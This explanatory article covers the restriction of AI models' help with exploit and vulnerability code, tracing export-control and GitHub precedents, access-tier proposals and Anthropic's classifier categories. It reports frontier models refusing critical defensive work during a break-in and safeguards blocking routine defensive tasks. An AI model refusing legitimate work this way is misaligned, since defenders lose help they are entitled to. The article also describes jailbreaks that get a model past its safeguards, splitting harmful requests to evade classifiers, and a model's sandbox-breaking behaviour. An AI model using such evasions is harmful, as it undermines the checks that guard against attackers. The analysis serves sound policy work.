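# Restricting who can obtain security-sensitive code from AI models

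## What does it mean to restrict security-sensitive code, and why is it proposed?

AI models that write code can also find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Since early 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have blocked much of this help for the general public while offering it, in tiers, to people and organizations that prove who they are and what work they do. This is a form of gated access, in which a developer provides a capability only to users or settings that meet stated conditions. The restrictions usually apply to certain kinds of requests rather than a whole model, so a user who cannot get attack code can still use the model to build a website. In April 2026, however, Anthropic restricted an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of chosen partners.

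### From flaw to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Getting from a vulnerability to an attack takes several steps. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models handle security requests, illustrates them with a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Security analysis explains the flaw. In this case, a PHP function that reads compressed files handled errors badly and could write data outside the memory set aside for it. A proof of concept is code that shows the flaw is real, typically by triggering it. For the PHP flaw, this is an input that crashes the program under a tool that watches for memory errors. An exploit uses the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal. A public exploit for the PHP flaw lets a stranger run commands on somebody else's server.

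The amount of work needed to turn a proof of concept into an exploit varies widely. A proof of concept shows only that a bug is reachable, "not that an attacker could use it to actually cause harm", as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). But for some flaws, the simplest demonstration already runs a command on the target, and an attacker only has to substitute a different command. Saebo and colleagues had security experts rate proofs of concept from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning the least work remained before an attack. They then gave two AI models a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. At level 4, one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without the proof of concept and on 26 with it. At level 3, it went from 14 of 24 to 17. Public collections of proofs of concept and exploits use the two terms inconsistently.

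A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file, use the network or start another program. An intruder who has slipped code into a running program generally needs system calls to affect anything outside it, so defenders try to limit them. Seccomp, a feature of Linux, lets a developer list which of the system's more than 300 calls an application may make. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a study of Seccomp's usability, describes a developer who had ChatGPT write the list and trusted the result, which wrongly permitted the call that starts another program. Although the request was low-level and full of details that an attacker would also care about, its purpose was entirely defensive.

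### Code that handles memory directly

A running program keeps its data in memory. In the programming languages C and C++, the programmer manages that memory directly by reserving space, writing to it, and releasing it. Neither language does much to stop a program from writing past the end of the space it reserved or using space it has already released. Neighboring memory may hold the information that determines which instruction runs next, so an intruder who controls what is written there can sometimes take over the program.

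Languages such as Rust, Java and Python have built-in checks against most of these errors. In June 2025, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance urging software makers to adopt such languages (NSA, 2025). ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* cites figures from the guidance showing that three-quarters of the exploits Google tracked in real attacks used memory flaws. At Microsoft, such flaws made up 70% of recorded vulnerabilities in 2016 and, more recently, about half.

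Many serious flaws are not memory errors. *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, from MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs types of software weakness, ranks the types behind 182 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Command injection, in which a program passes an outsider's text to the operating system as if it were a command, ranks first. Memory errors rank second, third and ninth.

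Google's experience with its Android phone software suggests that having AI models refuse to write any risky low-level code would fail. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the historical density of memory flaws at about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++, compared with an estimated 0.2 for Rust, though the Rust figure is based on a single near-miss in about five million lines. As Google wrote more of its new code in Rust, memory flaws fell below 20% of Android's total in 2025 for the first time. Even so, Vander Stoep called a ban on unsafe code "not workable", because an operating system has to interact with hardware, which requires working with raw memory. People who write drivers, firmware and browsers routinely work with the kind of code where dangerous flaws arise, and they also have to fix those flaws.

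### What changed in 2026

Only the models' skill was new in 2026. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "high" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026).

On April 7 Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which compared how often two of its models could exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic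 had not trained the model to do this. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a user gives it only a broad goal. In one test on known browser flaws, Astra also found and used two unknown ones.

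### One request, two purposes

When OpenAI opened its first vetting scheme on February 5, 2026, it used the ordinary request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to explain the central difficulty (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The person asking may want to patch the flaws and report them responsibly, or may want to break in. The request alone does not show which, even if the person says "my" and has the code, since anyone can download the source of a great deal of important software. Such requests are called dual-use because they can serve both defense and attack.

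In Anthropic's own research, for example, Carlini and colleagues used a prompt that essentially amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program," which an intruder could also type. They found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

Asking users to explain their requests doesn't help a developer much either. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) points out that whatever a system infers from the conversation comes from the user, who can make it up. A system that judges by content alone will therefore turn away some legitimate users and help some attackers. Attackers can deliberately cause the second mistake by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of innocent-looking ones. Wybitul's example is from virology, but the reasoning also applies to code. Anthropic takes a similar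 view of activities such as developing exploits and testing a company's defenses by attacking them. It says their legitimacy depends on who does the work and under what authorization, and neither fact is in the text of the request.

### Three policies, and the argument for the third

A developer whose model can do this work has three choices: answer everyone, refuse everyone, or answer some people and not others.

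The case for answering everyone is stronger than it may seem. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it breaks, first came into wide use, people worried that these tools would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, and today they are also an essential part of defense. The researchers expect language models to eventually become essential to defense too. They worry about the period before that, when attackers may use the new tools faster than defenders can repair old software.

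Refusing everyone protects against the model's misuse but also denies help to defenders. Some of OpenAI's security partners had already complained that earlier GPT models sometimes refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A worse case came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was dealing with a break-in. Saebo and colleagues report that frontier models refused to help with critical defensive work, and the company turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

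The policy of answering some is what IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls "Manage Access". It is one option within a broader strategy of giving defenders better tools than attackers have. (The same work recommends "Promote Access", or active distribution to as many defenders as possible, for capabilities that carry less risk.) Put together from the developers' statements and Wybitul's paper, the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

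1. AI models can now find serious flaws and write exploits that used to require scarce expertise.
2. Defenders and attackers want much the same help, and a request does not show which of them is asking.
3. So answering everyone helps attackers, and refusing everyone deprives defenders.
4. Premise: the developer can tell legitimate users from attackers well enough, by means that are hard to fake.
5. Premise: the developer can sort requests well enough to put the dangerous ones behind the gate and leave ordinary programming outside it.
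6. Premise: attackers whom the gate turns away have no equally good substitute, at least for as long as defenders need to repair their systems.
7. Therefore the developer should answer ordinary requests from everyone and keep the dangerous ones for users it has vetted. Defenders then gain more than attackers do.

Steps 1 to 3 are fairly well supported, though how much step 3 matters depends on how one weighs the long run against the next few years. The conclusion depends on the three premises.

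AI laboratories' trusted-access programs vet users and relax safeguards for those they approve. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user and the evidence of their trustworthiness as well as on the model. It also says that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, although OpenAI itself controls access to its models. Its answer is to rely on objective criteria such as identity checks, but these don't establish what a user intends to do. Wybitul expects simple identity checks to work mainly by leaving a record for later investigation and deterring some people, and would require professional certificates for the riskiest material. However, researchers in some countries have no way to get such certificates.

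Human experts find it hard to sort requests too. When Saebo and colleagues had three security researchers rate the same proofs of concept on the four-level scale, two raters gave the same level in only 52.5% of comparisons. They agreed in 82.4% on whether a proof of concept fell in the safer or riskier half of the scale, which is the judgment a gate needs. Where the line should be also changes over time. Anthropic tries to block its Claude Fable 5 model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix flaws that those models can find. The same request may therefore belong behind the gate one month but not a few months later.

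The harm from bad sorting depends on what the verification requirement replaces. Wybitul argues that if a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users cannot end up worse off, because they can either accept the refusal, as before, or prove who they are. This seems right, but it does not cover help that people used to get without verification. Requiring verification there makes every legitimate user lose at least some time and privacy.

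Critics of gating attack the premise about substitutes most directly. Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer at the security company Aisle, argues against gating in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, after making the best case for it that she could. That case is that models enlarge the group of people able to carry out sophisticated attacks, beyond spies who already have the skills, and that even a leaky barrier slows this down and makes it harder. Baloo replies that offense and defense draw on the same skills, so the barrier also holds up defenders, perhaps more than attackers. She compares it to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders, and advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries have capable models.

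The laboratories do not expect the barrier to last either. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that many models with such skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The argument for gating is therefore that it gives defenders a head start, and it matters how long they need. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that defending the world's digital infrastructure "might take years". When the company announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

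## Where did the idea come from?

Governments and software platforms were restricting exploit code before AI models could write it. The first of the two main precedents is a 2013 export-control agreement, which the United States took more than eight years to put into force. The second is from 2021, when GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, removed a researcher's proof-of-concept exploit. Both restrictions initially covered defensive work as well, and both became narrower after researchers objected.

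### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 at the time, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods need export controls. Under an export control, a seller must get a government license before sending an item abroad. The group cannot bind its members, so each country writes the agreed list into its own law. In 2013, Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" and certain network surveillance systems. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the change to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a legal analysis site, that they meant to control commercial spyware such as FinFisher, not the exploits that security researchers use.

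The agreement defined intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat protective measures. To qualify, the software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program would run instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this definition. To spare researchers, the drafters did not control intrusion software itself. They required licenses for the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and for the "technology" needed to develop it, which includes technical know-how. They also exempted debuggers and a few other engineering tools by name.

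Just Security's contributors accepted the drafters' intention but doubted that the wording achieved it. They questioned whether there was any real difference between a security auditor's rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and the program that installs it.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that altering a program's execution path is a basic technique of software engineering. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts running programs so that engineers can monitor, debug and patch them. Detours met the definitions of both intrusion software and a controlled tool for making it. They also argued that researchers make progress by exchanging tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically, so controlling these tools would slow research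 even if exploits themselves were exempt. They proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer without the user's permission, because surveillance depends on that step and most security research does not.

A year later, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) made a more general objection. A program's "standard" path is the one its developers intended, and nothing in the code reliably records that intent. Developers sometimes cannot say whether a feature is working properly or is a security flaw. A patch also makes a program follow outside instructions that its developers did not plan for. The drafters had described a technical capability to avoid judging anyone's intent, but their description depended on the intent of whoever wrote the vulnerable program. An AI developer that tried to list forbidden coding techniques would have the same problem.

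### The US proposal of 2015

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft required a license for exports to every destination except Canada and removed almost all the usual exceptions. It covered unpublished research on exploiting computers and products for penetration testing, in which a company has its own network attacked to find weak points. The Bureau would by default deny any application involving rootkits or zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It would look favorably on exports to some recipients, including US companies' subsidiaries outside certain countries and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The Bureau estimated that the application form would take 58 minutes to complete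 and said it did not know what impact the rule would have.

Part of the trouble came from the US draft rather than the 2013 agreement. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, Britain's version did not try to control exploits themselves or affect vulnerability reporting, while a plain reading of the US draft seemed to cover both.

Martin and Willis (2015), who worked on export compliance and browser security at Google, expected the company to need thousands of licenses, or even tens of thousands, because its engineers discussed flaws across borders by email, in bug trackers and sometimes in person, and any of these discussions could count as an export. Martin and Willis wanted a standing exemption for anyone who reports a flaw to the software's maker. The Register (2015) pointed out that a single researcher, unlike a defense giant, could not pay for specialist export lawyers, and that license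 applicants had to be legal adults, though many people in the field were young. Bratus told Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015) that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities", meaning that researchers cannot show that the flaws they write about exist without a working program.

These objectors were mostly predicting harm. One early effect of the 2013 change was closer to what privacy advocates wanted. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a leading seller of zero-day exploits, announced it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries.

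The Commerce Department withdrew the draft, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to change the agreement. The other members refused in 2016 but accepted new wording in December 2017. The controls had covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, and now covered only software for "command and control" of it. The members also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who served as a technical expert in the talks, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that export paperwork under the old wording could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

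However, the definition of intrusion software stayed broad. Two years later, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the debate and still found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously.

### The narrower US rule of 2021

That October, the Bureau published an interim rule in the Federal Register (2021) that still put these items on the control list but added a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. Under ACE, a company can send the items to most countries without a license. It still needs one for countries under the strictest US trade restrictions, for government customers in a longer list of countries, and for many private customers in some of those countries. Technology for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to incidents is exempt no matter who receives it.

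ACE also does not apply if the exporter "knows or has reason to know" that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorization. The 2021 rule gave more weight to the recipient and the purpose than the 2015 draft, which had relied mainly on what the software could do and where it was going. AI developers now try to find out who their users are and what they plan to do.

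The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to have minimal impact, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said the ACE exception depended so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. Martin and Willis had asked in 2015 for a simple flowchart showing when a license was necessary. The Bureau eventually published flowcharts for ACE, but an exporter still has to know how the US government classifies both the product and the customer's country.

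The rule took effect in March 2022. That May, the Bureau closed a potential loophole by adding the same condition on use to a separate exception for encryption products, according to Mayer Brown (2022), another law firm. The rule's own exception, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, was still in the US Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

US export rules do not cover published software, so a researcher may need a license to send an exploit privately to some foreign customers but not to post it publicly. The sites that host public exploits decide who can obtain them.

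### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. More groups began exploiting the flaws, and attackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States alone. About a week later, the independent researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub took it down within hours, and a spokesperson told Vice that the code concerned a recently disclosed vulnerability that attackers were exploiting.

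Jang did not object to the removal. Jang told Vice that the code needed some adjustment before it would work, and that the purpose of publicizing the flaws was to give people a last chance to patch. Others did object. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Moussouris argued that a public proof of concept can push organizations to install a patch. Other analysts replied that some small organizations cannot patch quickly. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* reported that many people suspected GitHub of protecting its owner, Microsoft. GitHub maintained that it was applying its existing policy.

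Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analyzing the exploit while attackers carried on. That seems right about attackers who already had working code. The removal could at most hold back attackers who did not, and the same is true of restricting access to an AI model.

In April 2021, GitHub asked for public comment on a new policy. Hanley (2021), in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, explained that the draft would forbid "actively harmful content" but welcome "at-rest code" for security research. In the final version, published in June as *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly allowed dual-use research and promised to assume that people post it with good intentions. It prohibited using the site in direct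 support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as data loss or downtime, and gave users a right of appeal.

GitHub's policy, now called *Active Malware or Exploits*, still lets the company restrict a particular copy of dual-use code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub to distribute it. Usually, people must then log in to see the code. Removal is a last resort, and restrictions are temporary where possible. Under this policy, GitHub would have had little reason to take down Jang's post unless attackers were fetching the code from GitHub itself. The company takes a different view of npm, a registry from which developers install ready-made components, because it considers npm a place for running code, not for research.

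GitHub can wait for signs of abuse because it hosts code that already exists and can see how people use its site. An AI developer has to decide whether to produce the code, usually before anyone has misused it, and most of what happens next takes place on computers the developer cannot see.

### Structured access to AI models

The AI developer has one advantage over GitHub and software exporters: it can keep the model and provide only its answers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described this as an emerging way to deploy AI safely. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while preserving access to the safe ones. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around the restrictions. Shevlane considered cloud services the best way to do this, because users who run the software on their own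 machines are much harder to control.

An export license covers an item that leaves the seller's possession. With a cloud service, the developer can apply its rules to every request, change them at any time, and close misused accounts. Structured access in this general sense does not specify who should get which capabilities.

### Differential access for defenders

*Asymmetry by Design*, a June 2025 report from the think tank IAPS, uses the term "differential access" for giving defenders better cybersecurity tools than attackers have. IAPS criticized developers for looking mainly at how people might misuse a capability and too little at whether important defenders could safely use it. IAPS argued that developers should favor defenders even when access is very restricted.

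IAPS described three approaches, which a developer can combine. Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer may release the model openly or give chosen defenders early access, financial incentives or help with adoption. This encourages experimentation but makes misuse harder to oversee. Manage Access is for medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities. It sets different limits for different users, which requires stronger identity checks and fine control over what the model will do for each person. IAPS warned that administering these limits could slow down legitimate defenders and widen the gap between rich and poor organizations.

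Deny by Default is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a national intelligence service. Only a few carefully vetted defenders would get access, under continuous monitoring. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments would have it. IAPS saw a serious danger in this approach. If someone steals the model or a rival builds an equivalent, most defenders will face attacks they have had no chance to prepare for. IAPS called this an "offensive overhang".

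To choose among these approaches, a developer considers the model, the defenders and its own goals. To rate the model's capability, IAPS recommended a scale like that of the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from no cyber skill at level 0, through apprentice and expert, to a well-resourced nation state at level 6. The developer should use the model's highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. IAPS used capability as a proxy for risk because risk also depends on factors that are hard to measure, such as how cheaply attackers could adopt the model. Safeguards can lower the effective level, but outsiders can raise it, often cheaply, by training the model further or connecting it to other tools.

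Defenders differ in how securely they can use the model and in how much other people depend on them. The developer's goals help determine which defenders should get access first. For example, a developer that wants to reduce flaws in widely used open-source libraries might choose security researchers and the libraries' maintainers. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets but often lack the staff to run advanced tools safely, so IAPS suggested giving priority to software suppliers and security firms whose work also protects them.

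IAPS also sketched how Manage Access might work in tiers. Major operating-system developers and security vendors would get the full model with minimal safeguards, and could use it to automate even clearly malicious operations. Smaller security companies and researchers could develop proof-of-concept exploits but could not get detailed plans for attacking a specific target. Everyone else would have ordinary access, with safeguards against dual-use cyber work.

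Of the four example schemes in the IAPS report, Scheme B, "Dual-Use Authorization for Security Researchers", is the closest to the trusted-access programs that OpenAI and Anthropic later built. The developer filters out requests for proofs of concept from most users but allows them from vetted researchers. The scheme is meant to make open-source software more secure by giving many white-hat hackers, who look for flaws to get them fixed, access to capabilities such as exploit generation. The other schemes are early access for startups that protect critical infrastructure, a small rapid-response group of major defenders, and a service that uses a closely held model to test other organizations' defenses.

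Because Scheme B admits so many people, it relies heavily on monitoring them afterward. IAPS said it put researchers below major vendors in its tiers partly because large numbers of users are difficult to vet. A developer that admits more researchers will help more projects, but it will also have more accounts to watch and more that attackers could steal.

In mid-2025, IAPS thought Promote Access suited much of the existing AI ecosystem because models did not yet pose widespread threats to public safety or national security. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released a model it rated "Critical". IAPS had expected access to become more selective as models improved, but its assessment of most models was soon out of date.

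### Access controls for individual answers

Wybitul approached the problem from the individual answer, where IAPS had started with the model and the organizations that might use it. The system in this proposal, published in May 2025, refuses ambiguous requests by default and lets users unlock particular categories of knowledge. It works as follows:

1. The developer and experts in a field divide the field's sensitive knowledge into categories by risk.
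2. They choose the proof that a user must provide for each category.
3. When the model produces an answer, the system checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does, the system checks whether the user has provided the necessary proof.
5. The system then answers, refuses, or takes an intermediate step.

In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If the system classifies an answer as restricted with high confidence, it refuses and tells the user which proof is missing. In doubtful cases, it can let the model write the answer, keep more detailed logs, and run another safety check before the user sees it.

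The categories have to be quite small to catch attackers who split up a harmful request. Wybitul wants experts to break a dangerous task into its components and judge how often each one is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent, since it lists the ingredients of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves.

Wybitul considered three ways to recognize restricted answers. A developer could train separate models with different knowledge, which would be hard to defeat but might mean maintaining dozens of versions. It could also build one model that keeps each kind of restricted knowledge in its own module and check the user's authorization whenever a module becomes active, but nobody had tested this idea. The most practical option today is a separate classifier. However, the classifier is sometimes less capable than the model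 it checks, and attackers can exploit the difference.

In biology, verification can be a small burden on users. An identity check costs less than $2 per person. Wybitul estimated that a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question related to pathogens would have affected only 0.85% of a sample of one million conversations with Claude. The estimate doesn't apply to software, because programming is one of the main uses of AI models. An equally crude rule for code would inconvenience a large share of users.

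Wybitul also acknowledged that linking requests to real identities creates risks of surveillance and leaks, that classifiers will sometimes block harmless answers, and that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that legitimate work needs. This last problem seems especially likely for code, since exploits and ordinary programs both open files, write to memory and connect to networks. For researchers who cannot get the required certificates, Wybitul suggested manual approval by the developer. Security research has no obvious equivalent of the government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

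### Who decides, on what evidence, and who is liable?

| | Who decides | What evidence counts | Where liability falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule of 2021 | The government sets the rule and issues licenses | Destination, recipient, and what the exporter knows about the intended use | On the exporter |
| GitHub's policy | The platform, subject to appeal | Signs that an attack is using the posted code | Outside the policy, which only restricts content and accounts |
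| IAPS | Mainly the developer | The defender's competence, security and importance to others | Unfair tiers could expose the developer to legal action |
| Wybitul | The developer, with experts and outside certifying bodies | Verified identity, affiliation or certificate | Left open, though liability rules may affect how strict the developer is |

Wybitul's system would accept a suitable credential from a skilled researcher who works alone, even if nobody depended on the researcher's work. Under the IAPS criteria, by contrast, a large vendor has an advantage because protecting it also protects its customers. Scheme B allows for independent researchers, but only if the developer chooses to run such a scheme.

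Both AI proposals leave most decisions to the developer, although governments can intervene, as with the 2026 export-control order on Claude models. The Bureau of Industry and Security and GitHub both published drafts and changed them after outsiders explained what would go wrong. An AI developer, however, can adjust its categories and thresholds without showing them to anyone. Wybitul suggests measuring the effects through partial rollouts before full deployment. This would show how many people the system blocks, but perhaps not why their work matters.

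Liability is the least developed part of the comparison. Wybitul does not say who should be liable if a verified user carries out an attack. Under the 2021 export rule, by contrast, exporters lose the exception if they know or have reason to know of an unauthorized use. If the same standard applied to AI developers, a developer could face greater liability for verifying its users and keeping detailed logs, because it would have more reason to know what they are doing.

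## Which code requests are restricted, and which are open to everyone?

Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to write ordinary software, review it and repair known flaws. Users need approval to write exploits or to break into a company's network to test its defenses, and Anthropic bans a few activities, such as extortion, for everyone. OpenAI has similar rules. Both companies restrict activities rather than specific functions or system calls in the code.

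Anthropic gave the more detailed account in July 2026, when it listed what it wants the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block. Fable 5 is the public counterpart of the company's restricted Claude Mythos 5. The classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and stop those they classify as risky.

### Anthropic's four categories

The most serious category is prohibited use. It includes ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, other malware, and the phishing messages that deliver it. Sabotage of power or water systems, attacks on the systems that route internet traffic, and the command-and-control servers through which intruders direct compromised machines are also prohibited. Anthropic blocks all of these because they help attackers far more than defenders. The imbalance is less clear for evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network,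 which Anthropic acknowledges defenders regularly practice. It prohibited both because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

High-risk dual use covers much of the daily work of professional security testers. They break into systems, give themselves higher privileges, move from one machine to the next and develop exploits. They also try to escape from virtual machines and containers, which are isolated environments for running software. The category also includes security assessments of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems. Testers deliberately imitate attackers, and only authorization distinguishes their work from an attack. Anthropic therefore planned to block the category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

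Low-risk dual-use requests tend to help defenders more than attackers. They include requests to scan systems that anyone can reach over the internet, test encryption protocols for research, and find flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction of them as a safety margin, because blocking some probably harmless requests helps a classifier miss fewer harmful ones.

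Benign use is everyday security work with little or no chance of abuse. It includes secure coding, debugging, translating code into safer languages, fixing simple or already identified flaws, configuring firewalls, analyzing logs, responding to break-ins, and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic did not intend to block any of this work and regarded any blocks as probable errors.

The list excludes some activities that sound as if they belong on it, including fraud that doesn't involve malware, cheating in games, stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, and bypassing the captcha tests that websites use to keep out bots. Anthropic has other classifiers for some of these and doesn't consider others harmful.

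### Finding flaws that other models cannot find

Searching for vulnerabilities falls into two of the four categories. Whether a search is high-risk or low-risk depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a user could already do with available tools. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, as well as very complex flaws that usually only top experts find.

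The rule is based on Anthropic's view, shared by much of the security profession, that disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers because defenders learn what to fix, though attackers do sometimes build exploits from public reports and patches. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that other models can find mainly deprives people who would repair it. But if no other model can find the flaw, a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

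Anthropic uses the same reasoning to grade jailbreaks. In one hypothetical case, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so Anthropic would give the jailbreak its lowest severity level today.

A real case came up around the time Anthropic made Fable 5 available again after a suspension. Someone had reported a technique that got the model to find several flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic called this a borderline case in which the safeguards were blocking routine defensive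 work as a precaution.

The rule is hard to apply to individual requests, though. People who ask a model to check a program usually don't know what is wrong with it, and a classifier can't predict whether the model will find an obvious mistake or something that no other model would have noticed. The rule also makes each developer's limits depend on its competitors' decisions. If a rival released an equally capable model with looser safeguards, Anthropic would have a reason to loosen its own, and if every developer followed the rule, the least cautious one would determine the limits for all of them.

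Anthropic soon adopted a distinction between source code and compiled binaries, which is easier to see in a request. At the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Reuters that the model would refuse even a student's request for help finding flaws in a software package, according to teiss, a security news site. The older Opus 4.8 would answer instead. By September, according to Fable 5.1's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had let all users search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, as it had already done with Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 still blocks the search for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software.

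Anthropic reasons that people who search binaries are more often attackers, because attackers tend to lack the source code, and that people who have the source are more often defenders. This is a rough guide, since a hospital checking a product it has bought may have only the binary, and an attacker can download the source of any open-source program. Anthropic accepts that it will block some innocent requests.

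Its test results give some support to opening the search for flaws while continuing to block exploits. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was no better than the older Opus 5 at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them. In one internal test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 triggered a memory error in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, but Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131.

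Two months later, the newest model was also better at finding them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Those bugs would count as high-uplift under the July rule. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, so if it keeps the September permission for source code, the public can now run bug searches that Anthropic would have restricted in July.

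### What moved between July and October

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of approved access with three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models would continue to "block most cyber work". The table shows the July list beside the later rules.

| Activity | July 2026 list for Fable 5 | Later rules, September to November 2026 |
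|---|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws | Benign | Open to everyone |
| Finding flaws in source code | High-risk or low-risk, depending on uplift | Open to everyone on Fable 5.1 |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | High-risk or low-risk, depending on uplift | Not open to the public on Fable 5.1 |
| Malware analysis | Benign | Part of Defense Access; public models may block it |
| Penetration testing and exploit development | High-risk | Part of Red Team Access |
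| Testing power grids or interbank transfer systems | High-risk | Part of Specialized Access |
| Command-and-control servers | Prohibited | Absent from the published list of bans |
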